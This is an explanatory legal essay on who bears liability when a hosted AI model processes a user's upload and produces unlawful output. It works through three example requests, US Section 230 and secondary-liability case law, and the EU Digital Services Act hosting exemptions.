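# Who is responsible for AI output when a user's material is processed on a provider's servers

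## The parties and the path of a request

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a company's servers and that people use over the internet. Many chatbots, image generators and office assistants are hosted models. The user types an instruction, often attaches a file, and gets back something new, such as an edited picture, a summary or a translation. Sometimes the result breaks the law or injures somebody. Several people and companies have contributed to it, and no single rule determines which of them is responsible. Lawyers apply older bodies of law such as copyright, defamation and data protection, newer statutes on AI, and the contracts between the companies involved.

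Three requests will serve as examples. In the photograph request, a user uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a sexualised version without the colleague's knowledge or consent. In the report request, a user uploads company papers and asks for a summary, and the summary falsely states that a named person was convicted of fraud. The papers mention the person but record no conviction. In the novel request, a user who has bought an e-book uploads the whole file and asks for a full translation and a new chapter, without the copyright owner's permission.

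The user's part differs a good deal between the two requests. The person making the photograph request asks for the thing that does the harm, while the person making the report request wanted an accurate summary and got a bad one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, describe a real dispute close to the report request, in which Google's AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. MacIsaac sued in Ontario, and the case was still open when they wrote.

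### Five roles, and how companies share them

The user makes the request. The deployer is the business or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, for example by building it into an application. The developer is the company that trained the model. The provider runs the model on its servers and makes it available to users (the EU's AI Act gives "provider" a narrower legal meaning). The affected person is someone who did not request the output but is harmed by it, such as a colleague, a person named in a summary, or the copyright owner of a novel.

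One company can hold several of these roles. For someone using the Claude app, Anthropic is the developer, the provider and the maker of the application. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways of doing so. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the provider. It operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's systems, while AWS supplies the login, the audit log and the bill. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS is the provider, since it operates the service and processes the data itself. In both cases, Anthropic is the developer and AWS takes the payment.

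Suppose an insurer builds a document summariser on Bedrock, and one of the insurer's clerks uses it to make the report request. The clerk is the user, the insurer is the deployer, Anthropic is the developer and AWS is the provider. The person the summary accuses has dealt with none of them.

The service terms in force on the day of the request are better evidence of each party's role than a brand name or an invoice. The date matters because terms change. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that allowed it to keep their inputs and outputs and share them with the model's developer, Anthropic. According to AWS's later documentation, *Data retention*, that setting is now obsolete. AWS keeps prompts and outputs for this model for up to 30 days and may have people review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Anthropic still makes human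 review a condition of access to the model, so it influences how AWS monitors the traffic, although it sees none of it.

### From upload to output

The table follows a request through a typical arrangement in which the deployer and the provider are different companies.

| Stage | Who can see the material | Who can change the result | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | User | User, by choosing the file and the wording | User |
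| Application | User and deployer | Deployer, by adding instructions or documents | Deployer |
| Input filter | Provider's automated systems | Provider, by setting what the filter lets through | Provider |
| Model | Provider's systems; the developer only if the terms allow it | Developer, through earlier training; provider, through its settings | Provider |
| Output filter | Provider's automated systems | Provider | Provider |
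| Logs | Provider's reviewers, within limits; deployer, if it saves the history | Nobody | Nobody, though the provider can suspend the account |
| Return or publication | User and deployer, then whoever receives it | User or deployer, by editing | User or deployer, by not publishing; a hosting site, by removal |

The affected person has no place in any row until the last, and often learns of the output only after others have seen it.

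Microsoft documents the server stages in detail for the models it runs on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Its filters check prompts and outputs in real time. The model is stateless, meaning it stores no prompts or outputs, and OpenAI has no access to either. Before the model processes a prompt, the service can add passages from a data source the customer has connected or from a web address in the prompt. In the report request, the false conviction could therefore have come from a document the deployer connected or been made up by the model, and nobody could tell which from the user's upload alone.

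Logging varies more than the other stages. At Microsoft, software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review. An AI model reviews them by default, and authorised employees step in where necessary. These employees need a manager's approval and can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. Microsoft lets some customers switch off the storage and human review of this material, although automated checks may continue. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all Claude Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and people at AWS may review what the software flags. If AWS's systems detect apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may block the request, keep the image for review, and report it to the authorities.

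Publication is a separate act from generation, and a different party may carry it out. A summary returned to one clerk has reached one reader, but if the user or the deployer's software posts it on a public website, anyone may read it. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, defines "dissemination to the public" as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A cloud company does not disseminate what a website's users post merely by supplying the site's underlying infrastructure.

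### Contribution, knowledge and control

Most legal tests in this field depend on what a party contributed to the output, what it knew, and what it could control.

The user provides the file and the instruction, the deployer adds standing instructions and perhaps more documents, the developer has shaped the model's behaviour through training, and the provider runs the computation. Since all of them contribute to the output, it is more useful to ask who added the part that makes it unlawful than to ask who contributed. In the photograph request, the user supplied the face and asked for the sexualised body that the model generated. In the report request, the user supplied a person's name and the model added the crime it attributed to that person.

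The most important distinction is between general awareness and knowledge of a particular item. A company may know that some people misuse image tools without knowing anything about a particular photograph. Under the European Union's Act, general awareness that a service also stores illegal content does not count as actual knowledge. A notice can give the company actual knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent business to identify and assess the content. American copyright law draws a similar distinction. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects online services from claims over users' material on certain conditions, and that courts have read its knowledge conditions as requiring knowledge of specific infringing activity. However, in a 2011 patent case the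 US Supreme Court accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. Recklessness does not meet that test, which requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Control consists of the contractual right to refuse or exclude someone and the practical ability to do so. Ochoa recounts two file-sharing disputes that show how a system's architecture affects control. Napster ran a central index of its users' music files, so it could search for infringing recordings and bar the people who shared them. A federal appeals court held that copyright owners were likely to succeed against it. Grokster and StreamCast distributed software with no central index and had no control over its use afterwards. They still lost in the Supreme Court, which held that evidence of an actual purpose to cause infringement could make them liable. The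 provider of a hosted model is in a position more like Napster's and arguably has more control, since its own machines produce every output.

Contribution, knowledge and control do not always belong to the same party. On Bedrock, Anthropic contributes heavily to every Claude output but knows nothing of the individual request, and it exercises its control in advance, through training and the terms it sets for AWS. The user in the photograph request has all three. The user in the report request supplied the papers and did not know the summary was false when it arrived, but could have checked it before passing it on.

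### Direct and secondary liability

A party is directly liable for its own unlawful act and secondarily liable for helping, inducing or profiting from someone else's. In an early American copyright case, the Kalem Company made a silent film of *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the reels to dealers. Theatres showed the film, and those showings infringed the rights in the story. Kalem had not shown the film itself, but it had advertised the reels for that use, and the Supreme Court held it liable in 1911.

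From 1971, US appeals courts applied two kinds of secondary liability in copyright. Contributory liability applied to someone who knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applied to someone who had the right and ability to supervise the activity and a direct financial interest in it, even if they did not know of the infringement.

The Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory copyright liability in March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were infringing. They cited more than 160,000 infringement notices and won a $1 billion jury verdict. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement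 or provided a service tailored for it. Cox had done neither. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the Congressional Research Service expects that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

That prediction concerns infringement by users. If the provider or developer itself infringes, the claim is for direct infringement, and *Cox* is no defense. Copyright owners therefore have more reason than before to argue that the company behind the model made the copy.

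Secondary liability also requires a wrong by someone else. There is one in the photograph request, so an affected person can try both direct and secondary claims. In the report request, the user has done nothing unlawful by asking for a summary, so unless someone passes the falsehood on, a claim against the provider or the deployer will probably have to be direct.

### A shield is not a claim

A liability shield is a rule that protects intermediaries (services that carry or store other people's content) from liability for that content. Section 230 in the United States is the best known. A defendant avoids liability if a shield applies or if the claim would fail even without one.

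In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether Section 230 shielded Google, because the complaint appeared to state little, if any, plausible claim. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google over Islamic State's use of YouTube, alleging both direct and secondary liability. The lower court had held that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

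A company that does not qualify for a liability exemption loses a defence, but the claimant must still prove that it is liable. Sony argued in *Cox* that the DMCA's protection would be pointless if internet companies were not already liable for serving known infringers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Justice Thomas answered that the statute "merely creates new defenses from liability". Similarly, under the preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act, the exemptions establish only when a provider of intermediary services cannot be liable. Whether it is liable depends on other EU or national law.

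### Why an upload is harder than a prompt

Lawmakers designed the liability shields for services that host what users write. A forum stores and displays a post, but the user is plainly its author. AI generation does not fit that pattern. Chaudhry, in *AI and digital governance*, observes that generative systems and their users depend to an extent on each other to create the content. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, considers who the author is when a model invents a claim about a public figure. The user started the exchange but did not write the claim, the developer built the model but did not produce that answer, and the model produced the answer but is not a legal person.

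Courts may decide who is responsible by looking at whose business the output belongs to. Schneier and Sanders report a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". They agree with the ruling because the software rewrites other people's words instead of relaying them. Tran is less sure that the line between a product's design and its user's conduct will stay clear as people shape outputs over long exchanges.

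An upload strengthens the provider's side of the argument. When a user types only a short prompt, the model supplies nearly everything else, but an uploaded novel already contains the plot, the characters and the order of the scenes, so the provider can argue that it merely processed what it received. Against this, the harm may have arisen in the processing, since the model drew the colleague undressed and made up the conviction. The novel request is harder because the protected expression came from the upload, the translated sentences came from the model, and the new chapter mixes the two.

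### The order of questions

The first step is to establish which company ran the model that day and under what terms, what material the model actually had, and whether anyone published the result. The legal questions then follow in roughly this order, although a court may go straight to a later one, as the Supreme Court did in *Gonzalez*.

1. Whose content is the unlawful part of the output?
2. Does a liability shield cover this party, for this kind of claim, in this country?
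3. If not, what claim does the affected person have, is it direct or secondary, and what must they prove about contribution, knowledge and control?
4. What duties do AI statutes and contracts place on the developer, the provider, the deployer and the user?
5. What could the provider refuse to do, and was it obliged to refuse?
6. What could it lawfully read, and what will a court treat it as having known?
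7. Did the model run on a company's servers at all, or on the user's own device?

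## Is the output the provider's own content? The test under US Section 230

In the United States, whether Section 230 shields a provider from liability for a model's output depends largely on whose content the output is. The law covers only information that someone else provided, so a provider relying on it has to argue that the unlawful part came from the user or another outside source.

### The words of the statute

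Congress passed *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) after courts had ruled that an online service that removed some offensive posts became liable for those it failed to remove. Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

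Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. Congress defined the service broadly, as one that gives multiple users access to a server, and a hosted model fits that description. A defamation claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker almost by definition. For AI output, the dispute is mainly about whether someone else provided the information.

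The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be content providers of the same information. The company must therefore show that the user contributed and that it did not itself create or develop the unlawful content.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it gives the provider no defence to a copyright claim over the novel request. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, apply the intellectual property exception only to federal rights, so Section 230 can still block a state-law claim there over the use of someone's name or face. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material.

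### How courts decide who provided the information

The first leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), concerned anonymous AOL bulletin-board advertisements for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing. They gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them and received abusive calls and death threats. AOL removed the first advertisement after Zeran complained, but more appeared, and he sued AOL for acting too slowly.

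Traditional defamation law distinguishes a publisher, such as a newspaper, from a distributor, such as a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the material is defamatory. Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL as a publisher but left it liable as a distributor once it had received a complaint. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected AOL in both roles. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anybody complained about. Since *Zeran*, services have kept their protection for other people's content even after receiving a complaint. AOL had not written any of the advertisements, so the court did not have to decide when a service itself becomes a content provider.

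The Ninth Circuit addressed that question in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. The legal newspaper Daily Journal explains that the court held the site lost its Section 230 immunity by making users disclose these characteristics in a drop-down menu. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users could write what they liked.

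Read literally, developing content "in part" could cover almost anything a website does to a post. The court read the term more narrowly, so that a service develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality".

1. Identify what makes the content unlawful, according to the claimant.
2. Find out who supplied that feature.
3. If the service had a hand in the content, ask whether its contribution helped to make it unlawful or merely helped to present or distribute it.

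The court illustrated the last step with two examples of editing. A website that corrects the spelling in a defamatory post keeps its immunity, since the post was already defamatory. But if a user writes that a named person did not steal an artwork and the website deletes the word "not", the website loses its immunity because the deletion made the post defamatory.

The test is whether the service contributed to the illegality, and the easiest mistake is to measure how much it contributed overall. A service keeps its immunity if its contribution is large but unrelated to the illegality, and can lose it by deleting one word if the deletion makes the content illegal. Roommates.com still won its case in 2012, because the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

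### A scale of operations on an upload

The table applies the *Roommates.com* test to seven things a hosted model or the software around it can do with a user's file. The answers from the translating row down are predictions.

| Operation | What the user gets back | Does the shield cover it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | The same file | Yes | The claim concerns the company's own conduct, such as a broken promise |
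| Searching | Passages from the file that match a query | Yes | The service adds a false description of its own |
| Extracting | Passages that the model selects | Probably | A cut changes the meaning |
| Translating | New words with the same meaning | Arguably | A mistranslation introduces the unlawful meaning |
| Summarising | New words with a condensed meaning | Uncertain; better if faithful | The summary adds or distorts a fact |
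| Altering | The user's material with new features | Depends on the change | The new feature is the unlawful one |
| Inventing | Material that was not in the file | Probably not | The user dictated the unlawful content |

A provider can find support in the statute for the middle of this scale. An interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", and Congress's list of what such software may do includes analysing, digesting, searching, reorganising and translating content. The provider can argue that it would be odd for a company to lose its protection by doing what Congress described. However, the list defines who may claim that protection, and a company that qualifies must still show that the information came from someone else.

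Translation and faithful summary are difficult because two plausible tests give different answers. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Goldman suggests that a recent ruling on Meta's AI could be read to mean that Section 230 covers only verbatim copying and not newly generated material, which would exclude every translation. Under *Roommates.com*, new wording matters only if it helps to make the content unlawful. If a user uploads a libellous letter and the model translates it accurately, the libel was already in the letter, so Section 230 would still apply. This test is the safer guide in the Ninth Circuit, where *Roommates.com* is binding, though a claimant would reply that the company is at least partly responsible for creating the translated wording.

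Selecting and combining existing facts can also create new content. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was the content provider of dossiers on individuals that it offered for sale. The court said a service loses Section 230 protection when it contributes to or "shapes" the content at issue. Goldman objects to the word "shapes", with some reason, because nearly every summary shapes its source.

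### The shield in the report request

In the report request, the unlawful part of the output is the false claim of a conviction. If the model made up that claim, the company supplied what makes the summary defamatory, and Section 230 probably does not protect it. The accuracy of the rest of the summary does not matter, because courts examine the particular statement in dispute.

The answer would change if the papers themselves falsely reported the conviction and the summary repeated it accurately, because the provider could then argue that the user had provided the information. But if the papers recorded a charge and an acquittal and the summary reported a conviction, the provider would be in the same position as the website that deleted "not".

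Applying the test requires evidence of the model's input, including any documents the deployer had connected. Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must prove that it applies. A provider that keeps neither the papers nor the prompt may find it hard to show that the accusation came from them.

The test also applies to each defendant separately. If the falsehood came from a document that the deployer wrote and connected to the model, the provider can attribute it to the deployer, who has no other source to name. A cloud company running another developer's model might argue that the developer provided the words. The claimant would answer that the cloud company's own servers generated them, and that partial responsibility is enough to make the output the company's own content.

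The user may have a defence too, because the statute protects users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the Supreme Court of California applied that protection to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A clerk who posts the false summary online could argue that the AI company provided the information. But the clerk asked for the summary, so the argument is weaker than it would be for a stranger who found it and passed it on.

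### The rulings on Meta's advertising tools

The closest court rulings concern fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), scammers impersonated a prominent businessman to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. The complaint alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished advertisements looked like. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the case because the extent of Meta's role was a question of fact.

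*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* involved text that Meta's AI had allegedly written. The plaintiffs joined WhatsApp groups through advertisements that used the names and faces of well-known financiers. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America. Scammers in the groups persuaded the plaintiffs to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese company. The plaintiffs say they lost more than $300 million when the share price collapsed.

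The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg issued in March. The plaintiffs pointed to three tools. One chose an advertisement's format and layout, another mixed and matched its components, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, generated new text and images. A Reuters journalist had tested the third tool by asking for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The resulting advertisement repeated that claim and added "steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written.

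Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that all the offending content came from the scammers. Seeborg disagreed, writing that scammers might have inspired such language, but it was "still the creation of Meta". Tushnet (2026) summarises the distinction in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, explaining that a service may structure the information its users provide but may not create it.

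The reasoning applies well to uploads, because the scammers had also supplied material for the tool to rework. But its authority is limited, because Seeborg assumed the allegations were true and did not find that Meta's AI had written the advertisements, and other courts are free to disagree.

Seeborg also allowed a claim for aiding and abetting fraud. The advertisements were so implausible that a jury could infer Meta knew they were fraudulent, and Meta's use of software to review them did not rule out that inference.

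On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose identities scammers had used. They said in their complaint that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements, and that Meta's algorithms had then delivered them to the people most likely to respond. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of the claims because Meta's targeting tools treated all content alike and the scammers alone had decided to put false endorsements in the advertisements. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

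In June, in the Northern District of California's *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a federal statute that bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with share purchases. The investors had avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that allegation brought their claims within the securities statute. They can sue again on a different basis, and Seeborg did not revisit the March ruling on AI.

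Another judge dismissed two related cases on the same ground in July. The investors have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026). The appeals court could decide on securities law alone, without addressing Section 230.

### Recommendations and the higher courts

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) suggests that a company can lose Section 230 protection without writing anything itself. TikTok's algorithm recommended another user's video of a "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting the challenge. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 did not protect it.

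Other appeals courts have protected recommendations. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites 2019 decisions of the Second and Ninth Circuits that treated recommendations as neutral ways of delivering other people's content. It also cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a California court held that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts.

If *Anderson* is right, Section 230 is very unlikely to protect AI companies for generated text. A court that treats a company's choice of someone else's video as the company's own speech will surely treat text generated by its model the same way. Rejecting *Anderson* would not protect the companies either, because a recommended video has a human author, unlike a criminal conviction that a model invents.

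No appellate court has yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers generated output. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring described Section 230's application to AI features that transform or summarise content as an issue of first impression. The firm thinks even a summary of customers' reviews could count as new content. It advises platforms to keep generation separate from hosting and to label AI output.

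### A defence that may come too late to save the cost of a trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* what kind of protection Section 230 gives. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of making Facebook and Instagram addictive and of failing to protect adolescents. When the trial judge allowed many of the claims to proceed, Meta appealed immediately.

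A defendant must normally wait for a final judgment before it appeals. It can appeal earlier if a ruling conclusively settles an important question that is separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. A ruling that denies immunity from suit often qualifies, because that immunity is a right not to face trial and would be lost if the case went to trial. A ruling that rejects a defence to liability does not qualify, because an appeals court can still overturn the judgment afterwards.

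The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. Meta relied on the statute's wording that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The court read those words as giving federal law priority over state law, and observed that Congress uses explicit language when it wants to spare a defendant from trial. For example, one antitrust provision mentions the cost and burden of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

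A defendant can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start. If the judge refuses, the defendant may have to hand over documents, produce witnesses and go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 protects it. The defendant can ask permission to appeal early, but the trial judge had already refused Meta's request in one group of these cases. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026), the ruling also ended Meta's attempt to stop a trial due to begin that week.

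For smaller companies, the expense of a lawsuit may matter more than the result. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that these companies will remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits they would eventually win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually* (2026) objects that the same court had often called Section 230 an immunity from suit. The judges acknowledged this loose wording but said they had never decided the point.

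AI companies are particularly at risk of failing to get a case dismissed early, because whether a statement came from the upload or from the model is a question of fact. *Forrest* and *Bouck* both survived early dismissal because of such questions. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) likewise finds courts more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity at this stage. Blavin was among the defence lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case. A provider that processes a user's material on its servers should expect to disclose its prompts, logs and settings before a court finally decides whether it is immune.

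### The case for protecting AI output

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or unlawful, and its output depends on the user's input. Courts have protected tools that suggest keywords to advertisers, even when the company knew that some advertisers were breaking the law. On this view, a tool that drafts the whole advertisement should get the same protection, and the case is even stronger for a tool that reworks a user's upload.

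The reply to the neutrality argument is that a keyword tool leaves the choice of words to the advertiser, while a generative model writes the statement the claimant complains about. The user's input may make the user a content provider, but the company can be one too. The neutrality argument is stronger where the output closely follows the input, as in a literal translation, than where the model adds a fact.

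The other main argument, similar to the one that persuaded the court in *Zeran*, is that providers will block lawful requests along with harmful ones if they are liable for what their models write. A cautious provider might refuse to summarise any document that mentions a crime, which would be a loss to lawyers, journalists and compliance staff.

Opponents can answer that AOL did not help write its users' posts, whereas AI companies can train, test and filter their models to reduce false accusations. They can add that a refusal deletes nothing, because users keep their papers and can write their own summaries. This answers only part of the objection, because no provider can yet prevent every error, and the easiest precaution is often to refuse.

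A company's liability depends largely on whether a court treats it as the creator of a customer's unlawful advertisement or only as a contributor. Baran and colleagues point out that a contributor is usually liable only if it knew what the customer was doing. A company treated as the creator may be directly liable, and some claims, such as false advertising under federal law, require no proof of intent. Baran and colleagues consider *Bouck* unprecedented because Seeborg accepted that AI-generated advertisements could be Meta's own creation, when he could have relied on material contribution alone.

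### The case against

The simplest argument against Section 230 protection is that the company's system composes the words. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that the output of Claude or ChatGPT is not the information of "another", because the company is largely responsible for creating it. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, suggesting that when AI generates poetry or polemics, it goes beyond choosing, analysing or digesting content and so is not protected.

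Gorsuch's remark about AI-generated poetry was not a ruling. Defenders of Section 230 immunity can also reply that a poem is a poor comparison for output based on a user's upload, since a translation of a 200-page report, for example, conveys information that someone else provided.

Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, agrees with the witness that it does not protect AI output. Wyden, now a senator, has said much the same. Their views are some evidence of what the law was for, but courts apply the text that Congress passed, and two legislators' opinions decades later do not bind them.

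The conduct of AI companies gives mixed evidence on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 in defending a lawsuit over its chatbot, and took this as a sign that the defence was probably invalid. However, a company may leave out a defence for tactical reasons. *CA AR117*, a California State Assembly resolution critical of the industry, asserts that large technology companies have begun to claim Section 230 protection for their chatbots in court.

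The argument against Section 230 protection is clearly stronger when the AI invents an accusation, because it fits both the statute's wording and the *Roommates.com* test. The provider's argument is at least as strong as the claimant's if the output is a faithful translation or extract.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed legislation to settle the question. The U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims related to generative AI. The *Deepfake Liability Act*, introduced in the House in December 2025, would exclude AI-generated content from that immunity, according to the Free Speech Coalition's bill-tracking page, *Deepfake Liability Act*. A company could argue that the exclusion would be unnecessary unless the immunity already covered AI. Supporters describe it as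 a clarification that would stop courts from extending the immunity by mistake.

Other bills would repeal Section 230 entirely. Senator Dick Durbin's office announced one in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) that would do so two years after the bill's enactment. A House bill would repeal it as of December 31, 2026, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes Senator Blackburn's proposed AI law, which would repeal Section 230, impose liability on both developers and deployers, and give individuals a right to sue.

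None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Full repeal would affect more than generated text, because a provider would also lose its protection for storing and searching what users upload.

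## Hosting exemptions in the European Union and India

European Union law also protects services that store what users upload, but unlike AOL in *Zeran*, a service can lose that protection by ignoring a complaint. The exemption is wider than Section 230 in that it covers every kind of illegal content, including copyright infringement.

### Carrying, caching and hosting

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, exempts providers of three kinds of service from liability. Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, which transmits users' information. To be exempt, the provider must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. Article 5 covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery to other users. Caching providers must not modify the information either.

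Article 6 covers hosting, which the Act defines as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", normally the user. A host is exempt as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. If the claim is for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes the content or disables access to it.

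None of the three exemptions prevents a court from ordering a company to stop or prevent an infringement, so they matter mainly when someone seeks damages or a penalty. The Act bans general duties to monitor users. Under Article 7, a company does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care, so safety filters alone do not disqualify a provider.

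### The neutral-role test

The EU Court of Justice has added a condition that a host must be neutral. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had bought other companies' trade marks as keywords so that their own advertisements appeared when people searched for those brands. The Court held that Google could rely on the hosting exemption if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew nor controlled what it stored. Charging for the service did not make Google's role active, but helping to write the advertisement or choose the keywords could.

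In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court applied the test to an online marketplace. eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service and take a fee without losing the exemption. But it would lose the exemption for particular offers if it had helped promote them or optimise their presentation.

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) concerned a video platform and a file-hosting service to which users had uploaded copyrighted works. The Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations did not show that a platform had specific knowledge of illegal uploads. It also held that using technology to detect infringing videos did not make a platform's role active.

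These cases protect a good deal of automated work on users' files, but that work leaves the files unchanged. A generative model does something closer to writing the advertisement in *Google France*. The preamble to the Digital Services Act excludes information from the hosting exemption if it comes from the provider instead of the user. This largely defeats the argument that the writing is automatic and no employee sees it, because automation may explain why the provider knew nothing about a sentence but does not make the user its source.

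### Why one exemption does not cover both the upload and the output

Article 6 protects a company for particular information, so whether the protection applies has to be decided for each item. The most common mistake is to decide once whether a hosted model "is a host" and apply that answer to everything it handles. The EU Court of Justice has not ruled on generated output, so the answers about it below are predictions.

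| Item | Who provided it | Does Article 6 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A file kept in the user's account | The user | Yes, unless the company learns that it is illegal and fails to act |
| A file processed and deleted at once | The user | Unclear, because the company stores it only to generate something else |
| A new summary or image | The company, at least in part | Probably not |
| The same output, saved in the chat history | The company, at least in part | Probably not, because saving it does not change where it came from |
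| Output that the user posts on an unrelated website | The user, as far as the website is concerned | Yes, for the website, on the usual conditions |
| Output posted by a chatbot's own account | The company that runs the account | Probably not |

Suppose one of the papers uploaded in the report request libels the named person, and the summary adds the false conviction. The person complains about both, and the provider deletes the paper the same day. The provider keeps its exemption for the paper, but that exemption does not protect it from a claim over the summary. The mistake can also favour the claimant, if proof that the summary was the provider's own content is wrongly taken to make the provider liable for every file in the user's account.

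A faithful translation is harder to defend in the EU than under *Roommates.com*, because Article 6 protects storage, and a translation is a new text that the user did not supply. Articles 4 and 5 do not help, because they allow only technical changes that leave the information intact. The provider would have to persuade a court that the translated text is still the user's information.

The answer also depends on what a cloud company sells. The preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. If an insurer rents a server and installs an open-weight model (one whose published parameters anyone can download and run), the cloud company has a good argument that it merely stores and runs its customer's software. The argument is weaker if the cloud company operates the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock.

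### Host, search engine or neither

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the Digital Services Act does not cover a standalone chatbot, because users request information but do not provide the information it returns. In their view, the Act applies only when somebody posts the output on a platform. They considered this a gap and wanted lawmakers to extend some of the Act's duties to generative models.

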